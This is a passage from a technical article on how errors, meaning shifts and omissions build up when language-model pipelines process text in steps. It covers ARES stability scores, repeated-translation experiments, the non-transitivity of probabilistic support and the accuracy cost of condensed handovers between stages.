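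Compression can remove risk, as when it dropped the unsupported detail about Norway from the asthma example. In Adams's terms, a step that contributed only to a dropped detail has a weight of zero, so adding up the risk from every step in the trace overstates the total. Correcting for this requires knowing which step contributed which part of the sentence, and a trace that lists only each step's inputs doesn't record that.

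### How ARES carries uncertainty forward

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), a method for tracking accumulated risk. Although designed for chains of reasoning, ARES applies to any sequence of claims in which later ones depend on earlier ones.

A chain in ARES consists of base claims, which the method takes as given, followed by derived claims, which a model inferred. An entailment model scores how strongly a set of premises supports a claim, from 0 to 1. In the paper's example, the premises are that Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the pavement as the sun sets, and the claim that she is going for an evening run might score 0.85. A chain is "hard-sound" if every derived claim scores exactly 1 given all the claims before it. Few real chains meet that standard,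 and it doesn't measure how bad a failing chain is.

ARES therefore estimates a graded score for each derived claim:

1. Include each base claim with a preset probability, such as 0.95 or 1.
2. Have the entailment model score the first derived claim against the included claims, and record the score.
3. Keep that derived claim as a premise with a probability equal to its score. Otherwise, leave it out for the rest of the pass.
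4. Score the next derived claim against whatever premises remain, and continue to the end of the chain.
5. Repeat the whole pass N times and average each claim's recorded scores.

The average estimates the claim's stability score, τ. If this estimate falls below a threshold, ARES marks the claim as an error. You et al. chose the threshold that worked best on labelled examples.

The asthma trial shows why it matters which claims the method keeps. Take S1 and S2 as base claims, both always included. The first derived claim is the bad sentence, "Among 412 adults with moderate asthma, attacks fell by 30 percent." The second is "Attacks fell in the group as a whole." Suppose that the entailment model gives the first claim 0.2. It gives the second 1 if the first is among the premises and 0.1 if not. The second claim's stability score is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A checker that read the bad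 sentence as an ordinary premise would have given the second claim full marks. (The scores are invented.)

Calculating τ exactly would mean averaging over every combination of included and excluded claims. With ten base claims, there are over 500,000 combinations for the tenth derived claim alone. Sampling is much cheaper. For a chain with m derived claims, every estimate falls within ε of its true τ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of passes satisfies

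N ≥ log(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

where log is the natural logarithm. For m = 10, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this gives log(200)/0.02, or about 264.9, so 265 passes are enough. Widening ε to 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 reduces the number to 67, 30 or 17. The proof uses the union bound again. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one estimate misses by ε or more to 2exp(−2Nε²), and adding this up over m claims multiplies it by m. Since the chance of a miss shrinks exponentially as N grows, long chains need few extra passes: a chain with 100 derived claims needs 381.

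You et al. tested ARES on ClaimTrees, a synthetic set of chains built from rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG". They removed one rule from each chain's base claims, which made the step that needed it and every later step unsound. With GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES reached a macro-F1 of 90.3 percent, 27.6 points above the best baseline. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps, so a method that labels every step the same way scores only about 33 percent when the two kinds are equally common.

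The next table compares the version of ARES that always includes every base claim with a baseline. The baseline used the same model but kept all earlier claims as premises, including unsound ones.

| Chain length in ClaimTrees | ARES, macro-F1 | All earlier claims kept, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.3 | 67.3 |
| 10 | 93.6 | 53.8 |
| 20 | 97.8 | 44.0 |
| 30 | 97.1 | 38.7 |
| 50 | 89.0 | 34.0 |

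At 50 steps the baseline is nearly useless, because once it accepts a false premise, the claims that follow from it look sound. When the researchers instead inserted errors that no later step relied on, the baseline did about as well as ARES.

ARES had mixed results on PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions containing errors. With GPT-4o-mini, ARES scored 64.0, and a language model that judged the whole chain at once scored 64.3. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the scores were 63.6 and 67.5. You et al. note that errors propagate less in natural datasets and that annotators don't always mark the propagated ones, so ARES has less to gain there. When the task was to pick the correct solution from a pair using only the final step's score, ARES succeeded 66 percent of the time, against 24 percent for the baseline that kept all earlier claims. When the choice used the average score over all steps,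 ARES succeeded 73 percent of the time and that baseline 79 percent.

The guarantee covers only the sampling. With enough passes, the estimates are close to the scores that the chosen entailment model implies, but if that model is wrong about a step, ARES will precisely estimate the wrong score. The method also takes the base claims as given, so τ does not measure truth.

Even the entailment model's "probabilities" are partly set by convention. In one setting, the model picks from seven labels, and the software converts "Likely" to 0.8 and "Very Likely" to 1.0. Twenty steps that are each 97 percent likely to hold could therefore all score 1.0, giving the whole chain a score of 1.0. If the steps were independent, the chance that all 20 hold would be about 54 percent. Rounding "Very Likely" up to 1.0 removes the small risks that a budget is supposed to add up.

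### Repeated translation as a test of the product rule

If each round of rewriting preserves the same share of the claims, the product rule predicts that the surviving share will shrink by the same factor every time. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, collected data that can be compared with this prediction. They had language models translate 150 short documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) out of English and back 100 times. After each round, they measured factuality with FActScore, which splits a text into small claims. In this experiment, the score was the share of claims that the original document supported, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

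In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after its collision with a large rock caused an explosion.

The choice of language made a large difference. With Llama 3.1 8B on the news articles, the average loss per round was more than four times as high through Thai as through French. (These averages are useful only for comparison. The figure for Thai, 0.018, can't have applied to all 100 rounds, because it would have used up the entire score in 56.)

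In the most complex chain, each round passed the text through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order before returning it to English, with Llama or Mistral 7B picked at random for each translation. Factuality was 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. The text lost nearly everything in the first ten rounds and then almost stopped changing by this measure. If the decay had been geometric from a starting score of 1, each round would have preserved about 75 percent of the claims, leaving practically none by round 100. Two simpler chains followed the same pattern, falling to 0.063 and 0.075 after ten rounds and to 0.04 after 100.

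One likely reason the rate of loss falls is that some claims are more fragile than others. The fragile ones disappear early, leaving those that translation seldom damages. The last few percent may also reflect claims so vague that a judge would accept them for almost any version of the story. Either way, a failure rate measured in the first few rounds would be a poor guide to the failure rate in the hundredth.

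Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, greatly slowed the loss in tests on 30 news articles translated through French. Near zero, factuality dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. This suggests that a chain can settle on a version of the text that the model reproduces almost unchanged, although Mohamed and colleagues describe distortion as unavoidable. Telling the model not to add, omit or modify any details also preserved more than simply asking it to translate.

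Rephrasing is closer than translation to what a paraphrase module does. When the researchers had models rephrase 30 news articles 100 times in succession, factuality fell more steadily than in the translation chains and did not clearly level off by the end. Llama preserved factuality best, and a chain that mixed three models preserved it worst. So the translation chains' pattern of an early collapse followed by a long plateau doesn't hold generally either.

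These experiments don't test local attribution, because nothing checked the individual rounds or repaired the failures. The models were also small by current standards, with seven to nine billion parameters, so the shape of the curves is more informative than the rates. FActScore measures the share of claims that the source supports, which is a more forgiving standard than requiring the whole text to be faithful. A text with one unsupported claim out of 20 scores 0.95 but is unfaithful by the stricter standard.

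### Adding a summary before the program

Wan and colleagues also added a step to GenerationPrograms in which a language model summarised each source document to filter out irrelevant material before the system wrote its program. An abstractive summary put the content in new words, an extractive one was supposed to copy sentences exactly, and a third type extracted sentences and then rewrote them. The researchers measured how faithful the summaries were and, separately, the attribution recall of the resulting answers, which this time cited whole documents.

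The product rule suggests that recall with the summary should be about f × r, where f is the share of the summary content that is faithful and r is the share of answer sentences that have support when there is no summary. The union bound gives a floor of f + r − 1, whether or not the failures are independent. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset and summary | Summary faithfulness | Recall without summary | Predicted by product rule | Floor from union bound | Measured recall |
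|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, abstractive | 92.5 | 91.6 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 79.7 |
| ASQA, extractive | 92.0 | 91.6 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 90.4 |
| ASQA, extracted then rewritten | 94.5 | 91.6 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.7 |
| LFQA, abstractive | 89.6 | 91.1 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| LFQA, extractive | 97.8 | 91.1 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 82.1 |
| LFQA, extracted then rewritten | 95.1 | 91.1 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 83.1 |

The match is poor. Measured recall is six points above the prediction for extractive summaries on ASQA and seven points below it for extractive summaries on LFQA. In five of the six rows, measured recall is below the minimum set by the union bound. Correlated errors can't explain that, because the bound holds for any correlation. So the columns can't be measuring failures of two steps in the same chain.

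There are several reasons why they might not be. MiniCheck, an entailment checker, scored the summaries, while AutoAIS scored the citations on ASQA and GPT-4o scored those on LFQA. Summary faithfulness is averaged over documents, but recall is averaged over answer sentences, and a single answer sentence may draw on the least reliable parts of several summaries. A program that works from summaries may also use different sentences and operations from one that works from full documents, so recall without a summary may not be the right second factor.

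Wan and colleagues also don't specify what the citations were judged against. They define recall as full support from the "cited sources", which in these runs could mean the summaries or the original documents. If it meant the summaries, measured recall covers only the second step, and multiplying by summary faithfulness was a mistake. If it meant the original documents, the comparison makes sense in principle, but the other mismatches remain.

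The extractive summaries on ASQA suggest that the judges also contributed to the prediction error. The prompt told the model to copy sentences exactly, so these summaries should have been almost perfectly faithful, yet MiniCheck gave them 92.0, slightly less than the abstractive ones. Either the model didn't copy faithfully or MiniCheck rejected some accurate copies. Rejecting accurate copies would make the prediction too low, as it was in that row.

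The measured values are more useful to builders than the predictions. On LFQA, extractive summaries lowered document-level attribution F1 from 94.4 to 87.7 but raised ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 32.3 to 38.4. On ASQA, they left attribution F1 almost unchanged and slightly reduced correctness. A budget based on the failure rates of separate steps would not have reliably predicted any of these results, so builders also need an end-to-end measurement.

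### Why decay need not be geometric

Pessimists apply the product rule to every token a model writes. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 100-token text is entirely correct only 37 percent of the time, and a much longer text almost never is. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) attribute this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and others, and reply that it treats all tokens alike and assumes their errors are independent.

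They cite a study in which only about 9 percent of tokens depended strongly on distant context. If these "key" tokens carry most of the risk, the chance of a correct text is roughly

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k of the n tokens are key, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key and other tokens. If e_non is close to zero, reliability depends on k instead of n. With 1,000 tokens and a 1 percent error rate on all of them, the chance of a perfect text is about 1 in 23,000. If only 90 tokens are at risk, it is about 40 percent.

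This slows the decay but doesn't by itself stop it from being exponential. If 9 percent of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and the formula still gives exponential decay. Arbuzov and colleagues get gentler curves by hypothesizing that k grows more slowly than n or stops growing. As they acknowledge, nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and their decay curves are argued from supporting evidence rather than fitted to data.

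Their other points don't depend on that hypothesis and apply to steps as well as tokens. Many errors are harmless, such as a poor choice of synonym. Models sometimes correct themselves, and a chain can do the same when a later step drops an error or when re-grounding lets it compare the text with the source. Sampling several outputs also helps when the errors vary between samples, but it does little when every sample goes wrong in the same way, as may have happened with many of GenerationPrograms' failed modules on ASQA.

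Errors also cluster, because after a serious mistake a model tends to continue consistently with it. One text may therefore contain many errors and the next none. For a fixed failure rate per step, clustering lowers the chance that a 20-step chain contains any failure from 43 percent towards 2.8 percent, but concentrates the failures in fewer texts. *The Architecture of Errors (2026)*, a sequel, cites a collection of 304,865 errors by 15 language models on mathematical word problems, in which the characteristics of the dataset shaped the pattern of errors. If text operations behave similarly, an average failure rate may hide a kind of document on which most chains fail, and a builder would need a separate budget for it.

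## The view that ordinary support does not chain

A chain can go wrong even when no step has failed, and an error budget doesn't account for this. The induction proof rules it out for strict entailment, but annotators and checkers judge ordinary support, which is not transitive. A can support B, and B can support C, while A does not support C or even refutes it.

### Chains that fail although every step passes

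In the classic example, if Tweety is a penguin, then Tweety is a bird. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably infer that Tweety flies, because birds fly. Yet the fact that Tweety is a penguin is a good reason to think that Tweety doesn't fly.

"Birds fly" is a generic, a generalisation that tolerates exceptions. Inferences from generics are non-monotonic, meaning that further information can undo them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, list 20 patterns of this reasoning. One that they count as uncontroversial is "Sparrows are birds, birds fly, so sparrows fly", which has the same form as the penguin inference. Another is the Penguin Principle, by which information about a narrower kind (penguins) overrides information about a wider one (birds). So a sensible person chains these inferences until more specific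 information overrides them. In a system that writes in steps, that information may be in the source but missing from the shortened version given to the step that needs it.

Sentences without generics can fail in the same way:

- A: "The shop locked its front doors at noon and admitted customers by the side entrance."
- B: "The shop locked its front doors at noon."
- C: "Customers could not enter after noon."

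A contains B almost word for word, so the step from A to B passes. A careful reader of B alone would infer C, so the step from B to C passes too. But A refutes C. The second step received only B, and a local check compares C only with B, so neither uses what A says about the side entrance.

A defender might answer that a careful enough reader would remember that shops can have two entrances. But PASCAL's annotators accepted that the cardinal in the shootout died in 1993, although that wasn't certain either. It would be hard to state a standard that allows that inference but forbids the one about the shop, and a standard that forbids both is close to strict entailment.

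Losing one word can be enough to break the chain. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give an example much like the earlier one about the crash survivors: "Some students managed to pass the exam" strongly suggests that some did not. Suppose the source reads "All twelve students managed to pass the exam." This strictly entails that some students managed to pass, which in turn strongly suggests that some failed. Both steps are acceptable, but the conclusion contradicts the source.

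Replacing a word with a more general one can do the same damage. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of people sitting around a rectangular table. We might infer that they are having a work meeting, until we learn that they are toddlers. The paper treats this inference as weak even without that detail, so a strict annotator would reject it. But a compression step that changed "toddlers" to "people" would remove the one word that made the inference absurd.

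In all these chains, an early step drops a detail and a later step fills the gap by assuming what is normally the case. Compression is meant to drop details, so the risk depends on whether any later step adds inferences, as steps that write a headline or answer a question often do. A step that only rewords its input is less likely to introduce this error.

### Why two strong links can make a worthless chain

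Suppose that A supports B when P(B | A), the probability of B given A, is high. Imagine records of 1,000 days on which shops locked their front doors at noon. On 990 of those days no customer could enter afterwards, and on the other 10 the shop used a side entrance. (The numbers are invented.) Then:

- P(B | A) = 10/10 = 1
- P(C | B) = 990/1,000 = 0.99
- P(C | A) = 0/10 = 0

Strengthening the second link doesn't help. If side entrances were in use on only one day in a million, P(C | B) would be 0.999999 and P(C | A) would still be 0. Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo (2015), in *Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities*, put the general point this way: the probabilities of the two links do not constrain P(C | A) at all. (They allow A to have a probability of zero, so for them this is true even when both links have a probability of 1. If A has a positive probability, two links of exactly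 1 do make C certain.)

They also work out what extra information would restore a guarantee. Write x for P(C | B), y for P(B | A), and t for the share of cases with A among all the cases in which A or B is true. Then

P(C | A) ≥ xy − (1 − t)(1 − x)/t

whenever the right-hand side is above zero. In the shop example t is 10/1,000, or 0.01, and the formula gives exactly 0. If shops had used a side entrance on 200 of the 1,000 days, with P(C | B) still at 0.99, the floor would be 0.95. The reason is simple counting. Ten exceptions to "locked doors mean no entry" can fill a group of 10 days, but they make up only a twentieth of a group of 200.

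For generated text, t is usually tiny. A source contains far more detail than a summary of it, so the situations in which everything in the source is true are a very small share of those in which the summary is true. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) offers another repair, adding the premise that A is probable given B. For texts, this means the intermediate text must support the source as well as the other way round. A close paraphrase can meet that condition, but a compression almost never does, because nobody could recover the dropped details from it.

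A guarantee that does work for any text uses a different second link:

P(C | A) ≥ P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The right-hand side is the probability, given A, that B and C are both true, and C can't be less probable than that. If both factors are 0.95, P(C | A) is at least 0.9025. The bound is the probabilistic counterpart of what Nair calls cumulative transitivity, in which the last step keeps the original premises. Logicians who study default reasoning make the same distinction. *Precise Propagation of Upper and Lower Probability Bounds in System P* sets out their standard set of rules, System P, which includes the cut rule in this form but not plain transitivity. In the shop example, P(C | A and B) is 0, so a check that included the source would reject C.

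### Screening off

A local check estimates P(C | B), but the guarantee depends on P(C | A and B). The two are equal if A does not change the probability of C once B is known to be true. If A also makes no difference when B is false, philosophers say that B "screens off" A from C.

They developed the idea mainly for another notion of support, on which A supports B if A makes B more probable (P(B | A) > P(B)). This notion isn't transitive either. Roche's *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support* gives an example with a card drawn at random. Learning that the card is a heart raises the probability that it is red from 1/2 to 1. Learning that it is red raises the probability that it is a diamond from 1/4 to 1/2. But learning that it is a heart lowers the probability that it is a diamond to 0.

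Tomoji Shogenji proved in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support* (2003) that screening off is enough to make this kind of support transitive. The argument starts by splitting P(C | A) into the cases with and without B:

P(C | A) = P(C | A and B) P(B | A) + P(C | A and not B) P(not B | A)

If B screens off A, then P(C | A and B) is just P(C | B), and P(C | A and not B) is just P(C | not B). Splitting P(C) in the same way and subtracting it gives

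P(C | A) − P(C) = [P(C | B) − P(C | not B)] × [P(B | A) − P(B)]

If A supports B and B supports C, both brackets are positive, so A supports C. Suppose a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that the card is red. The report raises the probability of red by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. It therefore raises the probability of a heart by half as much, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, from 0.25 to 0.45.

The formula also explains why, as *Transitivity and partial screening off* points out, disconfirmation is not transitive under screening off. If A counts against B and B counts against C, both brackets are negative, so their product is positive and A supports C.

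Roche showed in 2012 that full screening off isn't needed. It is enough that A doesn't make C less probable, whether B is true or false. Shogenji had already noticed a case of this kind, in which the Dalai Lama says, in Hindi, that he lives in India. Living in India is some evidence that he speaks Hindi, but saying so in Hindi is better evidence. A step that reduced the report to "The Dalai Lama lives in India" would lose information, but harmlessly, because that information favours the conclusion. The side entrance, by contrast, counts against the conclusion. Even Roche's condition isn't necessary, and later work has weakened it further. In *Screening off generalized*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021) trace the history back through Suppes's 1986 work and Eells and Sober's 1983 proof about causes.

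Combining the two notions doesn't make support transitive. *Evidential Support, Transitivity, and Screening-Off* (2015) describes stricter kinds of support that also require a high probability, a substantial increase, or both. If most shops stay open in the afternoon, the shop example meets all of these requirements at both links and still ends with a probability of 0.

A builder can safely rely on local checking only when the intermediate text screens off the source, meaning that it contains everything in the source that counts against the next claim. A local check can't confirm that this condition holds, because it compares the claim only with the intermediate text.

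### Hempel's special consequence condition

In 1945, the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed a principle under which support would chain if the second link were strict. His special consequence condition says that if evidence confirms a hypothesis, it also confirms whatever the hypothesis entails. Rudolf Carnap rejected the condition in 1950 for the sense of "confirms" in which evidence raises a hypothesis's probability.

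A standard counterexample, which *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* adapts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, is about a zoo animal that looks like a zebra. Its appearance confirms that it is a zebra. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule cleverly disguised as one. Yet its appearance makes a disguised mule more likely too, since a disguised mule would look exactly like that. With invented numbers, take 100 animals, of which 10 are zebras, one is a disguised mule and 89 look like neither:

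| Hypothesis | Before anyone sees the animal | After it turns out to look like a zebra |
|---|---|---|
| It is a zebra | 10% | 91% |
| It is not a disguised mule | 99% | 91% |

The evidence strongly supports the first hypothesis and counts against the second, although the first entails the second.

High probability, unlike ordinary support, carries over from a hypothesis to what it entails. A hypothesis can't be more probable than its consequence, so, as Roche notes, whenever evidence makes the hypothesis highly probable, the consequence is highly probable too. In the table, both end at 91 percent.

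If A makes B 95 percent probable and B strictly entails C, A makes C at least 95 percent probable, and the same holds for anything reached from C by further strict steps. The penguin and shop examples have the opposite order, with a strict step followed by a loose one. For builders, this means a system can interpret its source while it still has the full text, provided that every later step is strict. It is riskier for the system to shorten the source first and interpret it afterwards.

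### Sentences that change their meaning between steps

Other chains break because they violate the proof's condition that sentences keep their meaning when a system moves them. B has the same wording in both steps but a different meaning in each.

Pronouns are the simplest case, and they cause the same problem as "these skills" in the article on religious education. If a step receives only "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, its output may name the wrong person or company, based on names that remain nearby.

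Errors with relative dates can be harder to notice, because the sentence still looks complete. Suppose an article from 2019 contains "The bridge will open next year." An extraction step copies the sentence exactly into a briefing dated 2026, and a paraphrase step turns it into "The bridge will open in 2027." Each step passes if its checker interprets the words in the context that the step supplied, but according to the article the bridge was due to open in 2020.

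The meaning of a line can also depend on its heading. Metropolitansky and Larson had a model verify the claim that Nike's apparel unit sales in North America had fallen by a high single-digit percentage. The model found the right line, "Region where Nike saw a decline in apparel units by high-single digits", but missed the heading "NORTH AMERICA (GEO):" several lines above, and its summary of the evidence mentioned only "a region". It then wrongly concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim. A lost heading could as easily cause a model to approve a claim it should reject. If the heading had been "Figures withdrawn after audit", a step that received only the line below it would have passed the figures on as sound.

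A reported claim can also turn into a plain one, like the allegation about hidden deaths in the earlier example. Whether the report supports the plain claim often depends on the verb, as it did with "knows" and "hopes" in the example about Jo. Yanaka and colleagues sorted 30 such verbs into two equal groups, one including "know", "discover" and "admit" and the other including "hope", "estimate" and "argue", but they note that people's judgments are graded and vary with context. A reader who trusts engineers may well accept "Engineers estimate that the valve will last ten years" as support for "The valve will last ten years." If the source reads "A salesman said that engineers estimate that the valve will last ten years", one step may drop the salesman and the next the engineers, leaving an unqualified prediction that the source does not support.

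### Vague words and the sorites

Vague words can slide without any loss of context. The ancient sorites paradox starts with a heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something that is not a heap, yet after enough removals only one grain is left. Wording can move in the same way:

| Step | Wording | Share a reader might have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 62 percent of patients improved | 62% |
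| 1 | A clear majority of patients improved | 70% |
| 2 | A large majority of patients improved | 78% |
| 3 | The vast majority of patients improved | 86% |
| 4 | Nearly all patients improved | 94% |

The shares in the last column are invented, and readers would disagree about them. If a checker tolerates a shift of up to eight points, every step passes, yet the final text is 32 points off. A checker working exactly as intended would find no errors, so this is not the accumulation of errors that the budget view describes.

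Halving the tolerance would double the number of steps the slide needs but wouldn't prevent it. Shifts that went up as often as down would partly cancel out, but a model biased toward emphatic wording would push them all in one direction. Keeping the number in each version stops the slide. So does comparing each version with a fixed text, since "nearly all" is plainly wrong next to "62 percent".

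### Demanding strict entailment

Defenders of local attribution can reply that none of this affects the original argument, which was about strict entailment. If every step must be a strict entailment, we can no longer infer "customers could not enter" from "locked its front doors", and the proof applies again.

Strict checks also reject sentences that nearly everyone would accept. In an example from *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (2021), annotators would accept a text saying that airlines saw their costs grow as support for the claim that the airlines reported the growth. A strict check would reject that claim, arguably rightly, because a company can see its costs rise without reporting it. But it would also reject the good sentence about the asthma trial, as shown earlier.

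A strict checker is also hard to find. Arkoudas and Batzoglou describe the usual labels as "entailment by democracy", because they record what typical annotators think follows, including any shared fallacies. In 2006, Christopher Manning proposed using judges who were "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", and explicitly excluded academics who specialise in meaning. Researchers tried logic-based checkers from 2005 onwards, but the results were underwhelming. Statistical models that analysed sentences less deeply worked better and replaced them.

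Asking a language model to be strict may not be enough. Kirkpatrick and Sterken gave 28 models questions such as whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". The right answer is no, because "Cats are cute" allows exceptions. On average the models answered correctly 25 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when asked whether one could reasonably infer the conclusion. They either missed the difference between the two questions or read "cats" as "all cats". These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but a builder should test for the same mistake before relying on such an instruction.

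A less strict version of the reply keeps the loose inference but requires the system to write out its hidden premise. "Customers could not enter after noon" follows strictly from B if one adds "The front doors were the only way in, and nobody unlocked them again." The added premise becomes a leaf of the tree, like the background facts that Dalvi and colleagues' annotators supplied, and someone can check it against the source. In the shop example, this check immediately reveals the mistake. The drawback is that everyday inferences rest on many unstated assumptions, so the system has to write out a lot of them and must include the one that fails.

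### Making sentences self-contained

The decontextualisation module that Wan and colleagues suggested would fix most of the shifts in meaning if it ran before any other step. It would replace "he" with a name and "next year" with "2020", and add the missing region to the Nike example. It would not help with the penguin or shop examples, because a sentence like "The shop locked its front doors at noon" is already self-contained.

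The rewriting step can also fail, as it did in the Nike case. Metropolitansky and Larson's prompt told the model to include any sentences that supplied critical context, but the model still missed the heading. They note that such context is hard to identify when it is scattered or consists of fragments. Showing the model more text at once doesn't fully solve the problem. When they varied the number of sentences per prompt from 20 to 320, performance was best at 40 for news articles and 160 for novels, though by a small margin. They suggest that longer prompts preserve context but make relevant sentences easier to overlook, and that novels benefit more from context because their evidence is more spread out.

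### Carrying qualifiers along

The remaining reply is to keep a claim's exceptions, attributions and limits attached to it at each step. These qualifiers help B to screen off A. If B had kept the words "and admitted customers by the side entrance", the step to C would have failed its check.

It is hard to know in advance which qualifiers to keep, because that depends on what later steps will infer. The side entrance matters to a claim about whether customers could get in, but not to one about when the staff locked up. A system that kept every detail that might matter would hardly compress the text. A practical compromise is to keep the wording that most often blocks an inference, such as "except", "only", "according to" and the description of the group that a figure covers. This would have kept "who completed a year" in the asthma example, but probably not the side entrance, which looks like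 an ordinary detail.

The model that reads a qualifier also has to change its verdict because of it. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, tested whether nine language models revise their conclusions in this way. Each conversation gave default rules about invented things with names like "Kitylu", then added one fact at a time and asked whether a conclusion still held. Nearly all the models did better with facts that confirmed their current answer than with facts that defeated it. GPT-5.1 was right on 64 percent of the easier questions about default rules and 55 percent of the harder ones. Several models correctly reported that a new fact weakened the conclusion but still accepted it. The tested models had given an answer before the defeating fact arrived, whereas a checker usually reads the qualifier and the claim together, which may be easier. But a builder who preserves the side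 entrance through the whole chain still has to test whether the checker rejects C because of it.

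## The view that supported text can still leave out what matters

In the shop example, the lost detail mattered because a later step drew a false conclusion from what was left. A text can also leave out something important without any step drawing a false conclusion. Entailment limits what a text may add to its inputs but not what it may drop. "A and B" entails "A", so a step can discard half its input and still pass the check, and the next step can discard half of what remains and pass too.

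Take the asthma trial again, with S3 among the source sentences. Together they strictly entail this:

"Attacks fell among some patients in a trial."

The reader can't tell how many patients improved, by how much, or that 316 of the 412 didn't complete the year. The sentence would still be true if attacks across the whole group had risen by 8 percent.

When each step sees only the previous step's output and every check passes, a fact lost this way can't come back. If B entails C, anything that follows from C also follows from B, so once B no longer supports a fact, C can't support it either. Restoring the fact requires another input, such as a second branch or the source itself.

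Repair loops may speed up the loss of detail. A vaguer version of a sentence passes the support check whenever the precise version does, and sometimes when the precise version fails. A system that keeps the first new version that passes, as GenerationPrograms does, therefore favors versions that say less.

### Which omissions a check catches

Some omissions do break entailment. In these examples, all invented, a step shortens a passage about the trial:

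| Source | Shortened text | Still entailed? |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 96 patients who completed a year, attacks fell by 30 percent. | Among the 96 patients who completed a year, attacks fell. | Yes, but the size of the fall is gone |
| Among the 96 patients who completed a year, attacks fell by 30 percent. | Among all patients, attacks fell by 30 percent. | No |
| Attacks fell at every clinic except the one in Leeds. | Attacks fell at every clinic. | No |
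| Attacks fell at eleven clinics. At the twelfth, in Leeds, they doubled. | Attacks fell at eleven clinics. | Yes, but the exception is gone |
| Patients may take the drug for a year. They must have a blood test every month. | Patients may take the drug for a year. | Yes, but the condition is gone |
| Attacks fell because the clinics replaced old inhalers. | Attacks fell. | Yes, but the cause is gone |

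Generated text fails the check if it drops a restriction such as "who completed a year" or "except the one in Leeds", because the claim then covers more cases than the source supports. It still passes if it drops a separate claim, because the remaining claims are unchanged. Whether the check catches a missing warning about Leeds therefore depends on how the source's author divided the facts between sentences.

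Checking each sentence for support does not test emphasis. A summary could devote nine sentences to the eleven successful clinics and half a sentence to Leeds, and each sentence would be fully supported. Readers tend to assume that a text gives the most space to what matters most and leaves out nothing serious.

Omission alone doesn't make a text misleading, though. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions its model found in news stories into eight types, such as leaving out comparative data, playing down risks and simplifying complex issues. Simplification was more common in real news than in misinformation. Misinformation was less likely to leave out blame or severity, because many false stories depend on both.

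### What condensing costs later steps

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much worse a later step performs when an earlier one condenses its input. They split mathematics problems into stages, each a single call to a language model, and ran each pipeline two ways. In the strict version, every stage after the first read only the previous stage's output. In the full version, those stages also read the original problem. The model, the stage prompts and the limit on output length stayed the same. The "decomposition tax" is the accuracy of the full version minus that of the strict version.

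They tested 21 open-weight models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on two benchmarks, GSM-Hard and MATH-500. Each combination of model, pipeline and benchmark used the same 200 problems for both versions. Google's gemma-3-12B had the largest loss, 40.5 points on MATH-500, where it solved 15.0 percent of the problems in the strict version and 55.5 percent in the full one. A single call to the same model, with no pipeline, solved 79.5 percent. Twenty models ran the main four-stage pipeline on each benchmark, and the loss was statistically distinguishable from zero for 17 of them on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard. The newer gemma-4-12B, which solves 86.5 percent of MATH-500 in one call, still lost 37.0 points.

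The loss depended heavily on what the first stage passed on. Condensing handovers asked for "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", and pipelines that used them lost 15.2 points on average. Pipelines with handovers that preserved more lost 3.9. The condensing handovers were also lists while the preserving ones were prose, so Bu and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the two differences. These are gemma-3-12B's losses on MATH-500, in points:

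| What the first stage had to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus "every relationship stated between them" | 4.5 | 7.0 |

Adding those five words to the list instruction reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and three of four on GSM-Hard.

An invented problem shows why relationships matter. The first of three boxes holds 5 pens, and each of the others holds 4 more than the one before. How many pens are there? A condensed list might read "boxes: 3; pens in the first box: 5; difference: 4; asked: total pens". Every item is correct, but the list omits how the boxes are related, so a later stage could easily compute 3 × 5 + 4 = 19 when the answer is 5 + 9 + 13 = 27.

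The researchers used GSM-Hard to test whether the full version does better merely because its prompts are longer. They gave three models a placebo, in which blanks replaced all but at most one word of the problem. The placebo added at least 60 percent as many extra tokens as the real problem, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. Showing the later stages half of the problem also recovered almost no accuracy.

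### Where re-grounding helps

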